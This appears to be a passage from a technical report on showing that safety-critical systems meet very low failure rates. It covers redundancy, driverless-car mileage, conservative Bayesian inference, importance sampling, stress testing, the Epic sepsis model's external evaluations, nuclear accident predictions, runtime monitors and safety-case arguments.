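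Redundancy does not avoid the need for lengthy testing, because showing by experiment that redundant versions fail together rarely enough takes as much testing as showing that the system meets its target failure rate. For example, three teams might write separate versions of a program, with the system following the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything up to about 1 in 100.

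Separately written versions are also unlikely to fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on one in 1,000 of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails only once in a million runs, but any given pair fails together 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which using separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

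A developer's good record also adds little evidence. If ten projects using the same method have all met an extreme target, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next project will meet it is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Few methods have even that record, because a product must be in use for a very long time before anyone can confirm that it met the target.

Regulators have responded in different ways to the difficulty of demonstrating very low failure rates. The aviation guidance of the time asked for good practice rather than setting a numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no method could support one. Under UK nuclear industry guidelines, analysts could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate backup systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of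 Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) rejects some readers' view that the 1993 papers set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and cheap computers now allow simulated tests on a scale that was impossible in 1993. Targets have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, one hundredth of the failure rate allowed for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

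### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculations to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They used 2013 US figures for human drivers as the benchmark.

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
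| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the cars' true rate, and the two constants set 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The required distance depends heavily on how much better the cars are. If they halve the death rate, it falls from 11 billion miles to about 1.1 billion. If they improve it by only 5%, it rises to 215 billion.

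Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to drive the shortest distance in the deaths column and about 500 years to drive the longest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving before release that their cars would kill fewer people.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven enough miles to settle some of these questions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's own safety data. The table compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

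| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Even in the most severe category, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, still an 85% reduction. The evidence is weaker for individual cities and crash types. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time. There were nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.

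The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones, and a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it published the data and used peer-reviewed methods.

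Whether Waymo's vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers remains unsettled. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, with no deaths, to show a rate below the 2013 national rate for human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo covered, but that rate is a poor benchmark for city streets.

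The 2016 report was about testing before release, so none of this refutes it. Nearly all of Waymo's evidence comes from carrying passengers, and Waymo relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new version of the software is ready. The mileage total also spans changes to the fleet and software, so it is weaker evidence about the latest version than the same mileage on that version alone.

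### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far leave out everything engineers know about a system before they test it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis includes that knowledge but requires a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for so much detail. The details filled in without evidence can affect the result. With a standard "neutral" choice called the Jeffreys prior, about 19,200 failure-free demands are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is more than 10,000 fewer demands than in the earlier calculation, and the difference comes entirely from the shape of the prior.

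In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers specify only the part of the prior that they can defend. They then use whichever complete prior consistent with that part gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the engineers of a shutdown system are 90% confident, from their design reviews and proofs, that its failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. They will not commit themselves further. The regulator wants 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. In the worst prior, the 90% sits exactly at 1 in 100,000, the highest value the engineers' claim allows, where passing the tests is least likely. The other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000, where the system is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing. With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.00001 and *L* = 0.0001, the confidence after *n* demands without a failure is at least

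$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-L)^n}$$

This method reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 demands, instead of the 30,000 needed from tests alone. If the engineers were only 50% confident at the start, they would need about 32,700, slightly more than the classical calculation requires with no prior claim. The method therefore saves much testing only when the prior evidence is strong.

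The worst-case prior depends on which quantity the regulator asks for. If it is the probability of failure on the next demand, then after 10,000 successful demands the worst place for the remaining 10% of the prior probability is a failure rate of about 1.1 in 10,000. Testing would probably have revealed a much higher rate, and a much lower one would add little to the result. With this prior, the probability of failure on the next demand is about 1.4 in 100,000. Further successful tests bring it closer to 1 in 100,000 but never below, because the engineers' claim allows the true rate to be 1 in 100,000.

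Researchers have worked out the method in some detail for driverless cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list from one of the researchers involved, describes their work as a more realistic version of Kalra and Paddock's problem, since nobody would put a car on the road without some grounds for confidence. A developer that starts out 90% confident that its cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate needs about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the rate is below the human one. With 50% prior confidence, it needs 300 million. The researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the confidence the developer can justify beforehand.

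In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose basing the initial confidence in a neural network on how developers build and check it. They divide the network's error rate into a part that is unavoidable because the correct answers are themselves uncertain, a part due to the choice of architecture, and a part due to imperfect training. A proof that small changes to an image do not alter the network's answer, for example, could then support a claim about the error rate, and operating data would strengthen that claim. They illustrate the calculation with assumed confidence levels. Justifying a level such as 90% from a proof about particular images is the hard step, and they leave much of it open.

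The published theorems also assume that demands are independent, that the system does not change and that its environment does not change. A cautious prior does not compensate for breaking these assumptions. Retraining a network every month breaks the second, and moving a car to a new city breaks the third. Extensions of the theorems handle some of these changes.

### Importance sampling

Simulation can produce far more test cases than real operation, but under ordinary conditions nothing goes wrong in nearly all of the simulated runs. Nagy, Graics and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models*, which studies a car's electronic power steering unit with two controllers and three sensors for each. A controller always detects when a sensor shuts down, but it can detect drift only by comparing the sensors. If two of the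 three drift, they outvote the good one and the car may steer itself. The fault rates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the simulation has to concentrate on the rare faults.

Importance sampling does this by making the rare faults common in the simulation and then correcting for it. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of a situation *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate from *N* runs is

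$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ is a failure}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the ratio is the weight of the run.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three sensors on one controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting during the car's life. The chance that at least two drift is about 3 in a million, and an ordinary simulation needs about 33 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the simulation instead makes each sensor drift half the time, at least two drift in half the runs. A run in which only two particular sensors drift has a probability of 1/8 in the simulation and about 1 in a million in reality, so its weight is the ratio of the two, about 8 in a million. Three of the eight equally likely outcomes are of this kind, and the contribution from all three sensors drifting is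 negligible, so the weighted average is about 3 in a million, which matches the true probability. About 170 of these runs give the same precision as 33 million ordinary ones.

The estimate can miss failures that the tester did not think to make more common in the simulation. Suppose a voltage dip, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, also makes the car steer itself, and the simulation leaves it at its real rate. A set of 170 runs will almost certainly contain no dips. The estimate will still be about 3 in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, although the true figure is 13 in a million. A small calculated error therefore does not show that the simulation has covered all the ways to fail.

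Nagy and colleagues use a general-purpose probabilistic programming system so that engineers can describe faults in the same diagrams they use for design. The system uses variational inference, which is approximate, so a safety team would want to check it first on a small model for which the team can calculate rare-fault probabilities exactly.

### Searching for failures with adaptive stress testing

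When testers do not know how a system might fail, a program can search for failures. Adaptive stress testing treats the random events in a simulation, such as another aircraft's sudden descent, as moves that a learning program can choose. It looks for the sequence of events *x*₁ to *x_T* that makes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)$$

as large as possible while still ending in a failure. Since the sum is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, the search favours failures that could plausibly happen over bizarre ones. The program learns from near misses too, because a run that ends without a failure gets a better score if the aircraft came close. It needs no access to the inner workings of the system under test.

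The paper *Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In some of them, the aircraft crossed altitudes in the seconds before the pilots responded to the system's advice. Engineers can study such cases step by step and decide whether to change the system, much as they could with the conflicts that the formal analyses of ACAS X exposed.

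The 18% is the share of encounters in which a program that deliberately chose unfavorable chance events caused a near collision, so it does not measure collision risk. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou simulated dangerous encounters in which chance events occurred at random, an early version of the system had near collisions in about 0.025% of those encounters.

The probability of the sequence that the search finds can be far lower than the probability of failure, because a failure may come about through a vast number of sequences, each very improbable. Similarly, any particular sequence of 50 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million billion, yet every 50 tosses produce one. To estimate how often the failure occurs, testers can run importance sampling, using the search results to decide which events to make more common. If the search finds nothing, that shows failures are hard for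 that program to find, which is weaker evidence than knowing that they are rare.

A variant of the method runs two systems through identical events and looks for cases in which only one fails. The paper used it to find encounters in which ACAS X had a near collision and its predecessor TCAS did not. These encounters can reveal weaknesses in ACAS X, but they do not show that it is less safe than TCAS, because the search excluded encounters in which only TCAS failed.

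### Whether the simulation matches the world

Any probability from a simulation depends on how often the simulated situations occur in reality. Suppose a driverless car crashes on one in a million ordinary trips and one in 1,000 icy ones. If one trip in 10,000 is icy, the overall risk is 1.1 in a million. If one trip in 100 is icy, the risk is ten times higher, even though the car is the same. Testers can calculate the new risk without repeating the simulation by putting the new frequencies into *p*(*x*) and reweighting the same runs, provided those runs include enough icy trips. Doing this for every plausible set of frequencies shows how much the result depends on them.

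Engineers draw aircraft encounters from statistical models fitted to radar records. Some of these models are themselves Bayesian networks. The records contain many ordinary encounters but very few near collisions, so the models have to extrapolate for the cases that matter most.

The simulator can also get the consequences of a situation wrong. For example, the computed risk for ACAS X depended heavily on how fast the simulated pilots reacted, and only measurements of real pilots can show whether those reaction times are right.

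A further weakness is the test oracle, the program that classifies each simulated run as a failure or a success. If it misses half the failures, 30,000 runs with no reported failures support an upper bound of only 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that once simulation makes huge numbers of tests feasible, doubts about the oracle and the rest of the test equipment become the main constraint on what anyone can claim.

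In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) generated scenarios in a simulator and repeated a selection with a real self-driving car on a test track. Of the repeated scenarios, 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which tests to run, but it would have been a poor way to measure risk, since more than a third of its unsafe cases were safe on the track.

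The 93.3% figure is more worrying for a claim about rare failures. If one in 1,000 of the runs that look safe in simulation would be unsafe on the road, an estimated risk of one in a million is wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Showing that the simulator misses failures in fewer than one in a million such runs would take about 3 million real runs without a missed failure, which is as much real testing as the simulation was meant to replace.

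## Observation of models in operation

A model that passed every test before release can still fail in use because of distribution shift, which takes three basic forms. The event the model predicts can become more or less common, the inputs can change, or the relation between the inputs and the event can change.

### Three kinds of shift in the gas-leak network

Suppose the gas company installs the single-detector network, unchanged, at a new plant where leaks are ten times rarer. The true probability of a leak after an alarm is then

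$$\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.02\times0.999}\approx0.045$$

The network still gives a 0.32 probability of a leak after an alarm, so the plant shuts down after every alarm, and about 21 of every 22 shutdowns are needless. Engineers who know the new leak rate can correct this probability without testing the detector again. They multiply the odds of a leak by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones, about 0.099, which lowers the probability from 0.32 to 0.045.

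A change in operating conditions does less harm if the model receives data on what changed. If the two-detector network with steam also has a steam sensor, the probability of a leak after two alarms is about 1% when steam is escaping and 99% when it is not. If a new pipe makes steam ten times as common, both probabilities remain correct, and the 1% case occurs more often. Without the steam sensor, the same change lowers the true probability after two alarms from 0.48 to 0.08, but the network still gives 0.48 and the plant still shuts down.

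The relation between the inputs and the event changes as a detector ages. The detector may sound more often without gas, or less often with it. The network gives 0.32 in every row of this table after an alarm.

| Conditions | True probability after an alarm | Alarms in 10,000 checks | Missed leaks in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the developers assumed | 0.32 | 293 | 5 |
| Leaks ten times rarer | 0.045 | 209 | 0.5 |
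| False-alarm rate of 5% | 0.16 | 590 | 5 |
| Detection rate of 50% | 0.20 | 248 | 50 |

The detector in the last row is the most dangerous, because it misses ten times as many leaks as it should. Its failure is also hard to notice, because the number of alarms falls by only 15% and people don't investigate a detector when it is silent.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own figures for the model's AUC, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites.

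*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on patients who played no part in its development. The study compared the model's scores with the medical records from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was only 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases and gave about seven false alerts for each correct one. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

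*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It also said that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUC, which covers all thresholds, and the model would have missed more cases at a higher threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

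Epic's figures differ from the Michigan result partly because of how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis is not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

The mix of patients also affects how well the model performs. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Patel and colleagues list figures from nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% had it. A higher sepsis rate does not lower an AUC by itself. More likely, the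 two hospitals with the higher rate had more patients who were very ill without having sepsis, and the model could not distinguish them from those who had it.

A later Michigan study of about 77,000 patients found that the model's AUC depended heavily on when the predictions were made. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, and the researchers think the model was partly detecting that suspicion.

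In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Three outside evaluations followed in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested the new version at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) tested it at nine hospitals in one system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026, preprint) tested it at three hospitals.

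| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Model adjusted to local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff saw the alerts | Yes | No | No |
| AUC with one result per visit | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUC with every prediction counted, looking 8 or 12 hours ahead | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Visits with sepsis that the model flagged | 60% | 82% | 62% |
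| Visits without sepsis that the model flagged | 4% to 17% | 19% | 12% |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% to 26% | 11% | 14.5% |

The second version is clearly better than the first. At the same four health systems, the first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the second version's AUC fell by at most 0.03.

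The detection rates need more caution. The 60% is a design choice, because the researchers set each site's threshold to flag that share of cases. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of the total. Measured performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 from the same scores under three common definitions.

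The largest disagreement is over whether to count results per visit or per prediction. An analysis with one result per visit typically uses a patient's highest score, but staff receive alerts throughout the stay. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each prediction separately, they found about 24 false alerts for every true one, instead of six. Their AUC of 0.62 is much lower than those in the other two evaluations, probably in part because they used the unadjusted model. They also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay. Most sepsis starts soon after admission, so an analysis that mixes the hours can give a model a higher AUC merely because its scores are higher early on.

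None of the three evaluations measured whether the alerts helped patients survive.

### Predicted and observed core damage at nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has compared predicted and observed rates over a much longer period. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors worldwide in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one in 1,900 reactor-years. For three newer designs, the industry has predicted between 1 and 7 accidents in 10 million reactor-years. Even at the top of that range, the whole record would be expected to contain only about 0.01 accidents. Raju concludes that the record rules out such predictions, even if safety has improved greatly over time.

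This comparison is not entirely fair, because the predictions are for newer designs than the ones that had the accidents. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, gives predictions of 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for boiling-water reactors already operating in the United States. If the highest figure applied to every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents would be 1.2, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 24,000. Three of the eight were meltdowns at Fukushima with a common cause. If these are counted as one accident, the total is six, and the chance of six or more is still only about 1 in 600.

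Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors in this way. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as alike, but the predictions for US boiling-water reactors alone differ by more than a factor of ten. It also ignores the changes that operators made after each accident. The result also depends on which events and reactors the analysts include, and published estimates range from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. These objections are sound, although the Commission uses risk models in its own decisions and so has an interest in defending them.

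The US record alone is too short to show whether the US predictions are accurate. Raju's list has one US accident, Three Mile Island, in very roughly 4,000 reactor-years of operation. The US predictions give an expected number of accidents between 0.02 and 0.3 for that period, so one accident is unsurprising if the highest prediction is right and unlikely if the lowest is.

Operating data support the parts of these models better than the totals. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts assumed for individual components generally agreed with plant records, as did the estimates for four of five types of safety system. The totals also depend on which sequences of failures the analysts thought of and which failures they treated as independent. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent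 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

The worldwide record is therefore a good reason to distrust very low totals, but it cannot show how wrong the figure for a particular plant is. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. Accidents have already led analysts to change their models. The US reactor safety study of 1975 gave only cursory treatment to a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant that year, and analysts later developed detailed fire models.

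### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a model in operation so that operators can act before a fault causes an accident. One kind detects unfamiliar inputs by comparing each new input with the data used to build the model. In a Bayesian network, it can compute the probability of the current readings and flag those below a limit. For continuous inputs, a common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of the new input from the average of the old ones, scaled by their covariance. If a model has ten inputs that follow a joint normal distribution, 99.9% of familiar cases score below 29.6. With hourly checks, this limit would produce about nine false flags a year.

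When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a monitor's flags may be false. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, only about 4% of its flags are correct. The monitor also misses any fault that leaves the inputs looking normal, so a lack of flags does not show that the model is working correctly.

Drift tests compare a batch of recent data with what the model predicts, often with control charts, a method first developed for manufacturing. Other monitors compare the model's predictions with later outcomes, or test a sensor directly. The table shows the calculated chance that each of three simple monitors raises a flag at the gas plant. The first column of percentages is the false-alarm rate.

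| Monitor | Nothing has changed | Leaks ten times rarer | False-alarm rate of 5% | Detection rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a month with 35 or more alarms, or 7 or fewer | 0.3% | 2% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Follow up 20 alarms, and flag if 2 or fewer are real leaks | 2% | 94% | 35% | 20% |
| Release test gas 10 times, and flag if the detector misses 3 or more | 1% | 1% | 1% | 95% |

Each monitor detects one kind of shift well and the other two poorly, so the plant needs all three monitors. For example, only the test gas reliably reveals a detector that misses half the leaks.

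Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the sepsis model for drift by calculating its AUC for each week of their study, and found none in nearly six months. There were only about 240 sepsis cases a week, so chance alone would typically move the weekly AUC by about 0.014. The test would have detected a sudden collapse but could have missed a decline of 0.01 or 0.02. It also could not detect a change in calibration, which AUC does not measure.

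A monitor is useful only if someone has decided what happens when it reports a problem. The gas plant could ignore the computed probability and shut down after any alarm until engineers have inspected the detector. A sepsis team could return to regular checks by nurses. The fallback needs its own safety evidence, and it should not depend on whatever has failed. Shutting down after any alarm offers no protection if the detector fails to sound, so in that case the plant needs a spare detector. Stopping can be dangerous, as when an aircraft loses its landing guidance during an approach.

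### Outcomes that are late, missing or altered

Monitors that compare predictions with outcomes must wait for those outcomes, which may take months or years. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, for example, a hospital could track how well it predicts survival to five days. This works only if the earlier and later outcomes are closely related, and a new treatment could change that relation.

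Operating records can omit some outcomes. Plant staff who investigate only alarms can learn how many alarms are false but not how many leaks the detector misses. They could inspect the plant after a random sample of readings that raised no alarm, but with a good detector, only about one in 1,900 of those readings would coincide with a leak. Even if the detector missed half of all leaks, staff would need almost 600 inspections for a 95% chance of finding a missed leak. They can estimate how often the detector misses leaks much faster by exposing it to test gas.

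Doctors who act on a model's predictions can also prevent the events it predicts, which makes an accurate model appear to overestimate risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this effect. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure for each of 100 patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 20 patients then develop the condition, so the predicted risk looks twice as high as it should be. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 20%, and doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they will stop treating such patients, and the number of cases will return to about 40 in 100.

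A hospital could avoid this problem by withholding the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measuring its accuracy on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this becomes ethically difficult once the model is part of standard care, because patients without the output may be at greater risk. Hospitals can more easily run a silent test before they introduce a model, as Dutta and colleagues did, but this doesn't measure how the model performs afterwards.

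A harmful model can appear accurate for a similar reason. If doctors withhold treatment from the patients with the lowest predicted chance of survival, more of those patients will die, and the predictions will seem right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can keep a good AUC while it harms patients, and that a drop in AUC after a model is introduced may mean that it is helping them. Hospitals therefore need to compare patients' health with and without the model, in addition to checking its predictions against outcomes.

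Alerts can also change how doctors record an outcome. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably when the second version replaced the first, so the switch probably had little effect on this bias. Comparing the two rates cannot show any bias that alerts from the first version had already introduced.

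### Updates and old evidence

Updating a model limits what evidence about the earlier version can support. The AUC of 0.63 from Michigan is not evidence about the second version of Epic's sepsis model, though it remained relevant to the many hospitals still using the first. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the first version and 95 the second. Results from one hospital also become weaker evidence about another once hospitals adjust the model to their own patients.

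Frequent updates can prevent good evidence from accumulating. If engineers adjust the gas detector every year, they will never collect the 18 months of data at the same settings that the shutdown decision requires.

Some risk models are designed to be updated during operation. The risk barometer, a method from the oil and gas industry, scores the condition of safety barriers, such as valves and alarms, and converts the scores into failure probabilities to update the estimated risk of an accident. Updating the scores does not show that the formula converting them into probabilities is correct. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) calls the validation of such methods unexplored. It proposes comparing the results with past accidents and with those of another method, and having experts review them.

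When developers update a model, they can preserve some of the evidence from the old version by running both versions on the same recorded cases. If the two make different decisions in 30 of 10,000 cases, their error rates across the 10,000 can differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. That limit may be tight enough for a sepsis alert. For a shutdown system that is permitted to fail only once in 10,000 demands, the new version could still fail at about 30 times the permitted rate, so engineers would have to examine the 30 cases individually.

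Both versions can also run on live data while only one controls the decisions. The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues kept calculating the first version's scores in the background after they switched to the second, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. However, the alerts all came from the second version, so any effect they had on doctors' decisions could have influenced the outcomes used to judge both.

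## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain turned to safety cases after a government committee concluded in the 1970s that detailed rules had not kept workplaces safe. The rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and many were out of date soon after they took effect. Under a safety-case regime, the operator must identify the hazards, choose the controls and explain why they are enough. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces this history and lists oil and gas, railways, defence and cars among the industries that use safety cases.

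A written argument shows developers why they need each item of evidence and lets reviewers judge whether the evidence is complete, as Weaver, Despotou and colleagues explain in *Combining Software Evidence*.

### An argument for the gas-leak network

For the single-detector network, the main claim could be that the computer is right to shut the plant down when the detector sounds, meaning that the true probability of a leak is then at least 0.30. Engineers would break this into smaller claims that they can support one at a time.

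| Claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The false-alarm rate is at most 0.0224 | About 13,000 leak-free checks | Statistical |
| The detection rate is at least 0.85 | About 50 releases of test gas | Statistical |
| Leaks are present in at least 0.89% of checks | Inspection records, corrected for short leaks | Statistical |
| No condition at the plant, such as escaping steam, makes these rates badly wrong | A walkthrough with the people who run and maintain the plant | Qualitative |
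| The program computes what the network implies | Comparison with a spreadsheet that adds up every combination of leak and alarm | Deterministic |
| The first four claims stay true in use | Monthly alarm counts, followed-up alarms and regular test gas | Statistical |

The argument is flawed because the claims in the first three rows can all be true when the main claim is false. The limits in those rows come from a one-way sensitivity analysis, so each was calculated as if the other two numbers were exactly right. The earlier analysis of joint changes showed that errors of about 4% in all three numbers are enough to reverse the shutdown decision.

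To repair the argument, the engineers can replace the three claims with one about the combination. If *p* is the chance of a leak, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the main claim requires

$$\frac{p\,d}{(1-p)\,f}\ge\frac{0.30}{0.70}\approx0.43$$

The model's numbers give 0.48, which leaves a margin of about 11% for all errors combined. The engineers could instead follow up real alarms and count the leaks, but that would take about 1,400 alarms.

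Even the repaired argument covers only what happens after an alarm. A safety case for the whole plant needs another branch for leaks that the detector misses.

### The role and quality of each item

Douthwaite classifies evidence by its role as well as its type. Direct evidence shows that a claim is true, as the 13,000 checks do for the false-alarm rate. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, such as a record that inspectors confirmed the absence of gas during those checks. Reinforcing evidence lets the direct evidence support a more demanding claim. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, the design reviews and proofs were reinforcing evidence. They allowed 8,300 demands without a failure to support a claim that would need 30,000 demands from tests alone.

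The role of a piece of evidence depends on the claim. The spreadsheet comparison is direct evidence that the program calculates correctly, but only backing evidence for a simulation that uses the program. Douthwaite therefore gives each technique a type in advance but not a role.

He also adopts five qualities from earlier safety research for describing each item.

| Quality | What it measures | A question about the 13,000 checks |
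|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How directly the evidence addresses the claim | Did they use this detector, in its present position? |
| Coverage | How much of the claim the evidence addresses | Do they include winter, maintenance work and escaping steam? |
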